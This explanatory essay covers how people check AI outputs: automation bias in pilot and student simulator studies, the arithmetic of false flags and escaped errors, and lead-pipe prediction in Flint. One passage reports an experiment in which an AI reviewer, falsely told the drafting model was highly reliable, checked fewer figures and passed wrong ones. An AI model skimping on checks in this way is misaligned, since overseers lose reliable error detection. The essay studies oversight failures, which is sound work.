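# Human verification of AI outputs against physical evidence

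## What a human check of an AI output is

Hospitals, police forces, water utilities and software teams use AI systems with the understanding that the model proposes an answer and a person confirms it before anyone acts. This is a propose-and-confirm design, and the person who confirms or rejects the output is the checker. Its appeal is that the checker should catch the model's mistakes. Whether that happens depends a good deal on what the checker has to look at, which ranges from a bare answer on a screen to an exposed pipe in an open trench.

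Birdwatchers have worked this way since 2021, when Merlin, a free phone app, gained a feature that identifies birds by sound. The app records a bird and displays a species name, and the birder decides whether to report that species to eBird, an online database of sightings that volunteers review. In 10,000 Birds' *An Interview with Marie Hosch, an eBird Reviewer*, Hosch says the biggest mistake observers make is to assume that Merlin is always right. Reports of very rare species arrive with the comment "confirmed by Merlin", although the app only suggests a species and the observer has to confirm it. Tim Carney, who reviews reports for several Maryland counties, used to query up to 50 sightings in a typical migration season. In Audubon's *Merlin Is Magical, but It Still Makes Mistakes*, Carney says his workload has grown dramatically as more birders credit their identifications to the app.

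Goodman's *Humans outperform Merlin Sound ID in field-based point-count surveys* describes 144 counts in which a person and Merlin, an app that identifies birds by sound, surveyed the same spot together. The app's identifications were correct 86% of the time and the humans' 92%, and the app reported 12 species that were not there. Someone who accepts every name the app gives will be right about six times in seven, often enough that accepting names without checking can become a habit.

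### Approval, second reading and new evidence

Suppose Merlin labels a recorded call "Hairy Woodpecker". The birder may accept the name because it sounds plausible for the time of year. This is approval, the weakest check, in which the checker sees little beyond the output. The birder may instead do a second reading, replaying the recording and judging by ear the same data the model had. Or the birder may walk over to the tree and look up. Goodman mentions that Merlin can mislabel a red squirrel as a hairy woodpecker, an error the birder could easily catch by seeing the squirrel clearly.

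Looking up produces new evidence, which is relevant information that the model did not have. If that evidence comes from observing or measuring the thing itself, the check is physical. New evidence can also come from what a person already knows, such as a doctor who knows about an operation that nobody entered into the system. The kind of check doesn't depend on effort. A birder who replays a recording forty times is still doing a second reading, because the model already had that recording.

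The phrase "human in the loop" covers all of these. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses it for any approach in which people give feedback, validate output, make decisions or label data, and traces it to several traditions that have since merged. In aviation, the human prevents unintended harm; in the debate over autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, the human's responses become training data. None of these roles specifies what the person looks at before responding. The paper is mainly about AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on a user's behalf and pause now and then for permission. Users remain in the loop throughout, but they approve one prompt after another until they no longer pay close attention, a pattern known as approval fatigue.

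According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a workflow can include a person who sees too little, arrives too late, has no practical way to check the work, or has no authority to stop it. The European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, with an awareness of automation bias, and that the organisations using those systems assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, point out that the Act does not specify how people keep that competence once AI does the routine work. As they describe them, these duties also leave open whether the overseer examines anything besides the output, so a competent, trained and authorised person can still be giving approval in the weak sense.

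### Two kinds of error, and why most flags for a rare condition are false

People who work with automated aids make two characteristic mistakes. A commission error is acting on a wrong suggestion, as when the birder logs the squirrel as a woodpecker. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a warbler sings, the app shows nothing, and the birder, who is looking at the phone, doesn't notice the bird.

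*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports both mistakes in an experiment on software that warns prescribers about dangerous drug orders. Correct warnings cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect support raised them by 86.6%. When the software wrongly stayed silent, participants missed 28.7% more errors than a comparison group who had no software.

Scoring a model or a checker takes a reference standard, the test or record that the scorer treats as the truth. Against it, sensitivity is the share of real cases that the model flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it clears. Neither figure answers the question facing a checker with a flag on the screen, which is how likely this flag is to be right. That is the positive predictive value, and it depends on how common the condition is. With prevalence p, sensitivity s and specificity t:

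positive predictive value = sp / (sp + (1 − t)(1 − p))

REDMOD is an AI model that looks for early pancreatic cancer in CT scans. Its developers tested it on old scans from 219 patients whom radiologists had cleared but who later turned out to have the disease. BMJ Group reported in April 2026 that the model flagged 73% of them and correctly cleared just over 81% of the scans from a separate group of 539 patients without cancer. Suppose, for illustration, that a hospital runs a model with similar accuracy on 100,000 people, of whom 100 have the cancer.

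- It flags 73 of the 100 people with cancer and misses 27.
- It wrongly flags 19% of the other 99,900 people, which is about 18,980.
- Of roughly 19,050 flags, 73 are true. That is 0.4%, or one in about 260.

The healthy group is a thousand times larger than the sick one, so even a model that is working properly, with a modest rate of false alarms, produces far more false flags than true ones. If the hospital scanned only a high-risk group in which 1% had the cancer, about one flag in 27 would be true, which helps explain why REDMOD's developers want to test it in such patients before wider use. Higher specificity increases the share of true flags even more. *Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning* reports that PANDA, a pancreatic model from researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba, reached 92.9% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity for pancreatic lesions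 across 20,530 consecutive patients. With those figures, nearly half the flags in the invented hospital would be true.

Practice was messier. Wang, in *AI technology PANDA is helping doctors find deadly tumours in China*, a New York Times article, follows the system at a hospital in Ningbo, where it had analysed more than 180,000 scans that doctors had ordered for other reasons. It issued alerts on about 1,400. Doctors looked at the alerted scans and decided that only about 300 needed follow-up, and the programme helped them detect about two dozen pancreatic cancers, 14 of them early. So fewer than 2% of alerts, and about 8% of the cases doctors chose to pursue, ended in a cancer diagnosis. (Some of the remaining alerts pointed to something real, such as pancreatitis.)

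The Ningbo procedure combines two kinds of check. Doctors first look again at the alerted scan, which is a second reading, and then call in some patients for more detailed testing, which provides new evidence. The second reading removed most of the alerts, about 1,100, without further testing, but only the further tests could establish who had a tumour. Where such a test is a physical check, the share of flagged items it confirms is the model's hit rate, which does not account for cases the model failed to flag.

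### Automation bias, and the job that automation leaves over

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion and discount evidence against it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes a formal definition from Mosier and colleagues that psychologists often cite. The definition describes automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". By this account, the failure comes before the decision, because the person never gathers the evidence to weigh against the suggestion.

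Some of this follows from the job itself, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about chemical plants and flight decks. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the operator the rest, which is mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Laboratory studies had shown that when very little happens, even a highly motivated person cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour. Reliable systems make this worse, because operators stop monitoring equipment that has worked acceptably for a long time. Managers sometimes respond by making operators keep a written log, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a person can press a confirm button without checking the AI's output.

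Bainbridge's other point, which is harder to design around, is that the operator has to judge decisions the computer was installed to make better. The computer weighs more factors, faster and by more exact criteria. If human judgement was not good enough to make a decision, it is unclear how it can be good enough to approve one. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," Bainbridge concluded. This argument is convincing when the operator works in real time from the same readings as the computer, but much weaker when the checker has new evidence. Someone who digs up a pipe to check a model's prediction that it is lead can do so by recognising the metal, without having to reason better than the model.

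People also lose skill at work they seldom do. Gan and Gan cite a multicentre study of how often doctors detected adenomas, growths that can become cancer, in colonoscopies performed without AI. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4% of these procedures after AI assistance became available. The study was observational, so changes in effort or in the mix of patients could account for part of the fall.

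The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, states that people show automation bias "in some contexts", and that the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). According to the report, older work in aviation and monitoring found both commission and omission errors, and evidence from tasks involving generative AI has accumulated since the previous edition. The main new evidence it cites is a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants who reviewed AI-suggested annotations. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, and when they held a more favourable view of AI.

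The effort finding deserves the most weight because an organisation can act on it. It also fits the research described in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, which found that people engaged more with checking when it took less work or when the consequences of a mistake were more salient. Appeals to be careful have a worse record. Gan and Gan cite a well-known review that found the bias in both experts and novices, and neither training nor instructions had prevented it. Bengio and colleagues list possible remedies, including greater accountability, tasks that keep people mentally engaged and periodic drills that test for over-reliance, but they say the usefulness of these measures depends heavily on the setting.

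### How many errors escape

The protection that a check gives is a matter of simple accounting. Let e be the model's error rate, c the share of outputs that anyone checks, and d the share of errors that a check detects when it meets one. Out of all outputs, a share e are wrong, a share ec are wrong and get a check, and a share ecd are wrong and get caught. The rest pass. The escape rate, the share of all outputs that are wrong and still get through, is therefore:

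escape rate = e − ecd = e(1 − cd)

If 5% of AI outputs contain errors and people check every output, 0.5% of outputs get through with errors when checkers detect 90% of them, and 3.5% when they detect only 30%. Checking half the outputs at 90% detection lets through 2.75%, so checking half the outputs carefully misses fewer errors than checking all of them cursorily. A policy that "a human reviews every output" sets the share of outputs checked (c) at 100% but does not specify the share of errors detected in those checks (d).

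The formula assumes that wrong outputs are as likely to be checked as right ones, but in real procedures they can be more or less likely. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, treats the share of output that a human must still inspect as the commercially important number, and has the reviewer start with the answers in which the tool states least confidence. If stated confidence tracks accuracy, those checks find errors more often than random checks would, and fewer errors escape. When people review only flagged items, more omission errors escape because nobody checks the cases the tool missed. At Ningbo, doctors reviewed 1,400 alerts from 180,000 scans, and that review could not catch a tumour on a scan with no alert. For such procedures, it is sensible to calculate the escape rate separately for wrong flags and missed cases.

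*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) treats d as a result of time spent rather than a fixed trait of the checker. The longer a worker searches a draft, the likelier they are to find an error that is there, with diminishing returns. A worker who weighs the time spent checking against the later harm from a missed error will search less as the AI model improves. In Lijo's baseline case, the reduced searching exactly offsets the model's improvement. Until the model is good enough that checking is no longer worthwhile, errors get through at the same rate however good it is, and a better model only makes the work faster. This exact offset depends on Lijo's assumptions about how searching works, but a more general result does not: a worker who overestimates the model's reliability will never search longer or let fewer errors through as a result. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer in place of a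 person. When told that the drafting model made errors a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief and passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, while a correctly informed reviewer passed none.

Even a diligent checker will have a low d if they are wrong on the same cases as the model. Suppose the model errs on 5% of cases and the checker, working alone, on 10%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the checker is wrong on 10% of the model's errors as on everything else, and so can catch the other 90%. Chance alone would make both wrong on 0.5% of all cases. Error overlap is how often model and checker are wrong on the same case, compared with that chance figure. If both are in fact wrong on 2.5% of cases, the overlap is five times chance and d falls to 50%. If every one of the model's errors lies among the checker's own, d is zero, and a person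 who is right nine times in ten catches nothing. (This supposes a yes-or-no answer. With many possible answers, two wrong ones may differ, and the disagreement can prompt a closer look.)

A human and a model judging the same material can be expected to make some of the same mistakes, because a blurred scan is harder for both to read. Gan and Gan trace the formal treatment of this overlap to Sorkin and Woods, who in 1985 analysed a human and an automated monitor watching partly correlated channels. Deference increases the overlap, since a checker who adopts the model's answer also adopts its mistakes. The overlap can also be low. In Goodman's bird counts, the Merlin app correctly identified four species that the humans missed, and the humans identified eight that Merlin never got right, so Goodman proposes using the app as a second observer. Researchers have measured the overlap directly in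 cases where doctors check a language model's diagnosis.

### When a check pays

A check costs something every time, and it brings in money only when it stops an error. Per output, the expected benefit is e × d × L, where L is the loss from an error that gets through. Against this stands the cost of the check itself, K, plus the cost of rejecting outputs that were correct. If a share f of correct outputs suffer wrong rejection, at a cost of R each, the check pays when:

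e × d × L > K + (1 − e) × f × R

Suppose a model errs on 5% of outputs and each error costs $10,000. A check costs $200 and detects 90% of errors, but checkers also wrongly reject 2% of correct outputs, at $1,000 each. The expected benefit of checking is 0.05 × 0.9 × $10,000 = $450 per output. The expected cost is $200 + 0.95 × 0.02 × $1,000 = $219, so checking saves $231 per output on average.

If the checkers start deferring to the model and d drops to 30% as a result, the benefit falls to $150 and the cost stays at $219.

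| | Errors that escape | Loss from escapes, per output | Cost of the check, per output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 5% | $500 | $0 | $500 |
| Check that detects 90% | 0.5% | $50 | $219 | $269 |
| Check that detects 30% | 3.5% | $350 | $219 | $569 |

The deferential check is worse than no check. A checker who defers would presumably also reject fewer correct outputs, but even with no wrong rejections, the $150 benefit would not cover the check's $200 cost. With these numbers, the checker has to catch about 44% of errors for checking to be worth the money. The table also leaves out the risk that people downstream will be less careful because they believe somebody has checked.

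By the same calculation, a check that detects 90% of errors stops being worthwhile in this example once the model's error rate falls below about 2.4%. Lijo calculates in minutes and gets a threshold of 0.85% for a task in which an error takes five minutes on average to find, ten to repair, and ten hours to undo if nobody finds it. Before dropping checks, an organisation needs evidence that its model's error rate is below the threshold. Lijo calculates that establishing this with 95% confidence would take 352 audited drafts without a single error.

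Wrong rejections can do harm even when checking takes no time or money. If each one replaces a right answer with a wrong one, a check lowers accuracy whenever (1 − e) × f is greater than e × d. For example, if a model errs 1% of the time (e) and a checker detects half of its errors (d) but overturns 2% of its correct answers (f), the share of wrong outcomes rises from 1% to about 2.5%. REDMOD suggests how this might happen in a clinic. Radiologists who read the same pre-diagnosis scans as the model detected 39% of the cancers, while the model detected 73%. If a hospital acted on a flag only when a radiologist could independently see signs of cancer on the scan, it would find at most 39%, and the human check would discard nearly half of the cancers the model had found. A later scan or a tissue sample could confirm a flag without depending on what the radiologist can see on the original scan.

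It is useful to ask of any propose-and-confirm design what the checker can see that the model could not. A checker who only approves the model's output usually sees nothing more than the model did, and can catch only obvious errors. A checker who rereads the data can also catch cases where the model misread good data, unless the checker misreads them too. When the data themselves are misleading, because a recording is faint or the record of a pipe's material is out of date, a second reader has no better basis for an answer than the model had, so someone has to check the physical evidence.

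## Pilots and a false engine-fire warning

In the 1990s, psychologists at NASA's Ames Research Center and the University of Illinois at Chicago used flight simulators to study whether people check the physical evidence when a computer has already told them what is happening. The term "automation bias" comes from their work.

*Automation Bias* (1998), by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes the best-known of these experiments. The pilots came from "glass" cockpits, where computer screens replace most of the dials. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), they flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During the flight, the system that alerts crews to engine faults falsely reported an engine fire, while the other instruments showed a normal engine. The researchers had reminded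 the pilots beforehand that they had five other indicators of an engine fire.

Aviation Today reports that virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of this research, reports that all of them did. Yet the pilots knew the right procedure and had the means to follow it. On a questionnaire after the flight, they answered that a message from the alerting system was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

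Mosier and colleagues also found that when pilots explained their decisions, they were likely to "remember" cues that they would have expected in a fire but that had not been present. The pilots may have misread the panel during the flight, or they may have filled in the story later, when someone asked for reasons. The experiment can't show which. Either way, a checker's sincere statement that the evidence agreed with the computer is poor proof that the checker looked at the evidence. This matters for any organisation that audits its human checks by asking people to write down why they approved something.

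### The same task with and without an aid

The fire experiment could not have had a comparison group, because nobody can obey a false message that never appears. The researchers needed events that people could miss with or without a computer's help to find out whether automation makes people less watchful. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared two groups on the same simulated flight task. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the design in detail.

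Eighty students each "flew" eight trials of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map or one of four gauges moved into a red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this half that the aid was highly reliable but could make mistakes, and that the map and gauges were always right.

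Six of the 100 events tested for omission errors by having the aid fail to announce anything. Another six tested for commission errors by having it recommend something that the map or gauges contradicted.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Silent events missed | 41% | 3% |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 65% | none given |
| Correct responses on the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
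| Correct responses on all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The two groups faced the same events on the same screens, but their results on the silent events differed greatly. Only one student with the aid resisted all six wrong recommendations, and nearly a quarter followed every one. All of them could recall afterwards that the gauges and map were accurate, so they had not forgotten which source to believe.

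The aided group did better over the whole session, as the bottom row of the table shows. The paper's abstract states that people without the aid outperformed those with it, but this is true only of the events where the aid failed. On the figures in the report, students with the aid gave about 0.13 more correct responses for each event it handled properly and about 0.52 fewer for each event it got wrong. If those rates held, the aid would improve overall performance until it got roughly one event in five wrong. In the experiment it got 12 in 100 wrong, which is far more than anyone would tolerate in a real cockpit alarm. Relying on the aid therefore didn't make students worse at the task as a whole, but it made them much worse at handling the aid's failures, which is what a human monitor is supposed to be there for.

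Students playing a simple computer game for course credit may not represent pilots well, since they had little training and nothing to lose. Parasuraman and Manzey's review describes a comparison in which pilots with around 440 hours of flying experience detected more automation failures than non-pilots, although both groups showed the effect. The fire experiment also suggests that professional experience offers little protection when an alarm indicates a serious fault.

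### Accountability, training and a second crew member

In the 1998 study, Mosier and colleagues tested an obvious remedy, making people answer for their decisions. Telling some pilots that they would be accountable had no significant effect on their performance. When the researchers went back through the results, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it against other cues and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) had reported the same pattern among both students and pilots.

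This is limited evidence for accountability, because careful pilots may feel more accountable as a result of being careful. If so, making other people feel accountable would not help. In a separate experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, people who had to answer for their overall performance or for their accuracy showed less automation bias. At most, these findings suggest that accountability can help in some settings, and that telling professionals they are accountable may add little because they presumably feel accountable already.

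Skitka reports a more thorough test of training and crew size, with 144 students who worked either alone (48) or in pairs (48 pairs). The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong recommendations. One group learned that they could check its recommendations against the gauges and map, and a second group learned that they had to. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors, why people make them and how to avoid them. For half the participants, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with every recommendation.

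On average, participants followed 3.25 of the six wrong recommendations, or 54%. Those who had learned about the two kinds of error followed 43%, while those given the ordinary instructions followed 64%. Participants told that they must verify followed 55%, which was not a significant improvement on the ordinary group, and the "Verify" prompt had no effect. No kind of training reduced omission errors, and participants missed 31% of the silent events regardless of what they had learned.

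This difference between the two kinds of error makes sense, because a recommendation on the screen gives a trained person something to be suspicious of. When the aid misses an event, nothing appears to remind them of their training, and they will catch the event only if they were already watching the gauges. Alberdi and colleagues (2009), who studied alerting systems in health care, object to the word "over-reliance" partly for this reason. The word suggests an attitude that training could correct, when several different mechanisms can lead someone to miss what the computer missed.

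In the crew experiment, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, pairs were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the aid didn't announce, and as likely to follow its wrong recommendations. Two independent monitors should do much better. If each person misses 31% of the unannounced events, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same event only about 10% of the time (0.31 × 0.31). The pairs missed about three times as many as that. In effect, the two students tended to miss the same events, so the second added little protection.

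Skitka points to social loafing, the tendency of people to make less effort in a group than alone. In an earlier experiment that the report cites, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors detecting brief flashes on a screen as people working alone. The set-up of the crew experiment may have contributed too. The "co-pilot" had 75 multiplication problems to solve, standing in for a real co-pilot's other duties, and only the "pilot" could press the buttons. The students also had no practised procedures for cross-checking each other, as airline crews do. A parallel study at NASA found automation bias in two-person crews of real pilots, but it had no pilots flying alone for comparison, so it could not measure the effect of adding a second pilot.

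The crew result still casts doubt on fixing a weak check by adding a second checker, as the European Union's AI Act does for some biometric matches. The second person is not checking independently if they look at the same screen, know that someone else is also looking and have already seen the computer's answer.

### When following an alarm is reasonable

Calling all this "bias" assumes that people ought to have behaved differently, and for a fire alarm this is not obvious. Let p be the probability that an alarm is right, F the loss from ignoring a real fire and S the loss from shutting down a healthy engine. A pilot who has no other information should obey the alarm whenever:

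p × F > (1 − p) × S

If ignoring a real fire is 100 times as bad as a needless shutdown, a pilot should shut down the engine even if only one alarm in 50 is real, so by this standard the pilots did nothing wrong.

But the pilots did have other information. They could look at the remaining indicators and then decide. As with any check, looking pays when the average loss it prevents is greater than its cost, k, which here includes the attention it takes and the danger of letting a real fire burn for a few more seconds. If the indicators settle the question, that means:

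k < (1 − p) × S

When an alarm is right 999 times in 1,000, checking the engine is worthwhile only if the check does less than a thousandth as much harm as a needless shutdown. A busy pilot with a very reliable alarm might therefore be right to skip the check, even though this would occasionally mean shutting down a healthy engine. One such mistake alone doesn't prove that the pilot's policy was bad.

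How bias could be proved depends on how the mistake came about. Parasuraman and Manzey distinguish commission errors in which the person never looks at the contrary evidence, looks at it without taking it in, or takes it in but gives it too little weight. Not looking can be a sensible way to save effort. Looking without taking in the evidence is a failure of attention, since nobody chooses to do it. The clearest case of bias would be giving too little weight to evidence that the person knows is more reliable than the computer.

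Skitka tested for that last possibility with written scenarios. In one, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engined aircraft. The computer indicated that engine 1 was on fire, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students learned how reliable each source was and then chose which engine to turn off, in 18 versions of the problem. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the average was 0.01. Students generally followed the more reliable source. Scenarios about a car and a nuclear power station also produced averages close to zero.

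So people did not give the computer's output extra weight when the two sources were side by side. But in the car and nuclear scenarios, where one source called for action and the other implied that nothing was wrong, students tended to favour the source that called for action, even when it was the gauges. The false fire message also called for action while the other instruments implied none was needed, so some of the pilots' compliance may have come from a preference for acting. That preference is reasonable when inaction could be disastrous, and it is not specific to computers.

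If the problem is that the students and pilots didn't look, their defence has to be that looking wasn't worth the effort. Some evidence from the 1999 experiment supports this. Students who thought the aid had given more wrong recommendations followed fewer wrong ones (a correlation of −0.44), which is consistent with people checking more when they trust less. Skitka's text states this result backwards at one point. The cause could also run the other way, since someone who catches a wrong recommendation knows that there was one. The aided group's better overall score also supports the defence.

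The rest of the evidence fits this explanation less well. If trusting the aid saved the students attention, they should have had more to spend on other things, but they did no better at the joystick task than the students without the aid and found the session no easier. They also didn't overrate the aid. It gave correct recommendations 94% of the time, and their average estimate was about 82%. By that estimate, nearly one recommendation in five was wrong, and the gauges that could expose the mistake were on the same screen. They gave these estimates at the end, so they may have trusted the aid more during the flights. Even so, they don't seem to have carefully decided that checking was a waste of effort.

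The case against the pilots rests mainly on their own testimony. They said that an alarm alone did not justify a shutdown, so they can't also have judged it good enough to act on without further checks. A pilot who had knowingly relied on the alarm would not have needed extra signs of fire to explain the decision. Some caution is needed because people in a simulator expect the experimenters to create emergencies, and a false shutdown there does no harm. Even so, "reasonable reliance" fits the pilots' actions much better than their own understanding of those actions.

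The contrary evidence in these experiments was unusually reliable and easy to get. The students knew that their gauges were infallible, and the pilots had just heard which indicators to consult. Reminding them to use this evidence had very little effect, and an instruction to verify worked no better on the screen than in training. In the scenarios, each student had the gauge readings and the computer's message on the same page, and the students gave the gauges proper weight. Reading a page without time pressure is much easier than flying, so the comparison is only suggestive. Skitka concluded from it that designers should build systems that encourage, or even force, operators to consult several sources before they can act, and should make the computer's message less dominant on the panel.

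## Predicting lead water pipes and digging to confirm

In Flint, Michigan, researchers built a model to predict which homes had lead water pipes, and crews tested its predictions by digging. Once they could see the metal, they had little reason to defer to the model. But each hole was so expensive that it mattered a great deal where they dug.

In April 2014, a state-appointed emergency manager switched Flint's water supply to the Flint River, and officials failed to treat the new water against corrosion. The water corroded the pipes, and lead got into the drinking water. Each home is connected to the water main by a service line. The public part of the line runs from the main to a valve near the kerb, and the private part runs from the valve into the house. The two parts can be different metals. The city decided to replace every service line that contained lead or galvanised steel, which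 US regulators also treat as hazardous if it has ever been downstream of lead.

Nobody knew which homes had these lines. According to *ActiveRemediation* (Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues, 2018), officials eventually found more than 100,000 handwritten index cards in the water department's basement, along with a set of annotated maps. Michigan Public published a breakdown of the city's records in February 2016. Of 56,254 parcels of land, 4,376 had some lead in the line, roughly 13,000 had galvanised or "other" lines, and 13,179 had lines of unknown material. Contractors received about $5,000 for replacing a line and about $2,500 for digging one up and finding safe copper.

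### Predict, inspect, replace, update

ActiveRemediation is the procedure that Abernethy and colleagues developed while working with FAST Start, the city's pipe-replacement programme. It repeats four steps:

1. A model gives every home a probability of having a hazardous line. It combines many small decision trees, and its inputs include the home's age, value and location, the old city records and water-test results. A second statistical layer adjusts for differences between neighbourhoods, and pulls the estimates for places with few digs towards the city average.
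2. An inspection rule picks homes for a cheap look at the pipe. It picks at random, but favours homes where the result would teach the model most, typically those with a predicted risk near 70%.
3. A replacement rule sends the full digging crews to the homes with the highest predicted risk.
4. The crews record what they find in a mobile app, and the team updates the model before the next round.

The cheaper check was a hydrovac inspection, in which a truck loosens soil with a jet of water and sucks it out to expose the pipe near the kerb. It could cost as little as $250. If the pipe is copper, the city saves a $2,500 dig, so at these prices the city should inspect first unless the model's predicted probability of a hazardous line is above 90%. Abernethy and colleagues work through an example of 1,000 homes, 770 of them with hazardous lines. Sending full crews to every home costs $5,747 per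 line replaced, and inspecting every home first lowers this to $5,325.

A hydrovac can't dig through pavement, and its operators said that 20–25% of attempts failed. Route Fifty's *How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019), a reprint of an Atlantic article, reports that in mid-2018 lead turned up in pipes that had seemed to be copper. Inspectors had missed some of the lead because the small holes uncovered only part of each pipe.

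### What the first digs could show

By late September 2016, crews had dug at 171 homes and found lead in the public part of the line at 165 of them, or 96%. The city's records had implied that 40% of those homes would have lead in either part. That month, Michigan Public (2016) reported that the researchers now expected 20,000 to 25,000 lead lines in Flint. Officials had been planning for up to 10,000.

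The digs showed that the records were badly wrong about those homes, but the 96% figure could not be generalized to the whole city. FAST Start had picked homes with high lead levels in their water and especially vulnerable residents, such as small children and pregnant women, and most were in three neighbourhoods. The researchers knew this and pressed for hydrovac inspections across a broader range of homes. City of Flint's *Number of Service Lines that Need Replacing in Flint Rises to 29,100* (2016) reports that, after inspections at 159 homes, the team estimated that 52% of lines needed replacing, while acknowledging that this might be too high.

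Crews replaced Flint's last known active lead line on 31 July 2026. City of Flint's *Flint Reaches Historic Milestone* reports that, of about 31,930 addresses, 18,950 had copper throughout and 11,600 had their lines replaced. The city disconnected another 1,380 lines at properties where the owner refused access or couldn't be found. The hazardous share was therefore between 36% and 41%, depending on what the disconnected lines contained, which is lower than the 52% the modelling team estimated in 2016. A random sample of 159 homes has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the gap. The 2016 estimate also covered all 55,000 parcels, including many vacant homes, while the final count covered far fewer addresses. The University of Michigan's *Getting the Lead Out* credits the team's modelling with finding that the true share was "closer to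 40%", but it took years of digging to establish the lower figure.

Abernethy and colleagues also compared the city's records with what inspectors and crews found at almost 6,800 homes. The percentages below come from their counts.

| City record | Homes checked | Copper throughout | Lead in the public part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 1,489 | 75% | 24% |
| Copper/lead | 1,076 | 10% | 86% |
| Galvanised or other | 2,094 | 5% | 92% |
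| Lead | 84 | 29% | 65% |
| Unknown | 2,034 | 7% | 90% |

Lines recorded as "unknown" contained lead more often than lines recorded as "lead". Anyone who took the records at face value would have gone to the wrong houses, but a model can learn from past digs what each entry usually means, so the researchers kept the records as one of its inputs. The most important finding for safety is that nearly a quarter of the lines recorded as copper contained lead. These homes were not a random sample, so the figure for the whole city could be quite different.

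### How accurate was the model?

Abernethy and colleagues scored the model by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen hazardous home a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. They tested the model on homes they had kept out of its training, and report an AUROC of nearly 0.92 in their summary and an average of 0.939 in their detailed results.

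That is a good ranking, but AUROC does not depend on how common lead is, so a city can't use it alone to estimate how many of its digs will be wasted. That estimate also requires a cut-off for flagging homes. With the researchers' cut-off, the model flagged 97% of the hazardous homes in the test and wrongly flagged 27% of the safe ones. (The paper swaps the names of the two error rates at one point, but its other figures are consistent only with this reading.) About 77% of the homes in the data were hazardous, so about 92% of flags were correct. If the same error rates applied where only 40% of homes were hazardous, about 70% of flags would be correct.

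The test may also have been somewhat easy because the researchers set aside homes at random. A test home could have neighbours in the training data, and houses on one street often have the same pipes. Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz (2020), in *Getting the Lead Out*, point out this problem and describe setting aside whole neighbourhoods instead.

Abernethy and colleagues also simulated their procedure on the 6,505 homes whose pipes were already known. In the simulation, 98% of replacement visits found a hazardous line, compared with 81.2% of FAST Start's actual visits, and the cost per replacement fell by 10.7%. The actual rate doesn't measure the model's performance in the field any more than the simulated one does, because the model had only a limited part in choosing which homes to visit for replacement. Its part was limited because replacements raised political and logistical problems that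 inspections did not.

All these accuracy figures come from the model's makers. Abernethy and Schwartz later co-founded BlueConduit, a company that sells such predictions to water utilities. The final citywide count comes from the city and the state, which had no such stake in the model.

### The year without the model

In 2017, according to Route Fifty, crews dug at 8,833 homes and replaced the pipes at 6,228, a hit rate of 70%. Michael McDaniel, the retired general who ran FAST Start, put the rate for the last few months of that year considerably above 80%. The city then gave the work to AECOM, a large engineering firm, which disregarded the model's predictions. In 2018 AECOM's crews explored 10,531 properties and found 1,567 hazardous lines, a hit rate of 15%. Webb and colleagues analysed the city's excavation data and found that the 2018 rate stayed below 20% in every month. At the prices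 they use, each replacement cost about $22,000 at the 2018 rate, compared with about $6,300 at the 2017 rate.

A poor handover was part of the cause. AECOM's project manager said the firm had only a "heat map" of the city, while Schwartz said his team had offered its database, with a score for every address. He sent the manager five emails between January and May and got no answer. But the city also deliberately chose to dig more widely. Mayor Karen Weaver wanted crews in every ward, and later wanted them to dig at every house in the areas they visited, because residents complained when crews checked a neighbour's pipes but not theirs. The project manager doubted that residents would trust a computer model's prediction that their pipes were safe.

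So the fall in the hit rate doesn't measure the model's value by itself. Crews had already worked through some of the worst areas, and the city had fewer hazardous lines than first thought. The Rockefeller Foundation, which has funded BlueConduit's work, compares the model's 70% with 14% for "more conventional methods". That comparison treats the 2018 programme as another method of finding lead, but much of its digging was deliberately done whether or not lead was likely.

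Comparisons within a single year are fairer. In 2018, there was still plenty of lead to find in the places marked on the model's map. From January to August that year, crews dug at only 163 homes in the Fifth Ward, where the model predicted the most lead, and found lead at 156. In the Second Ward, they dug at 1,220 homes and found lead at 46.

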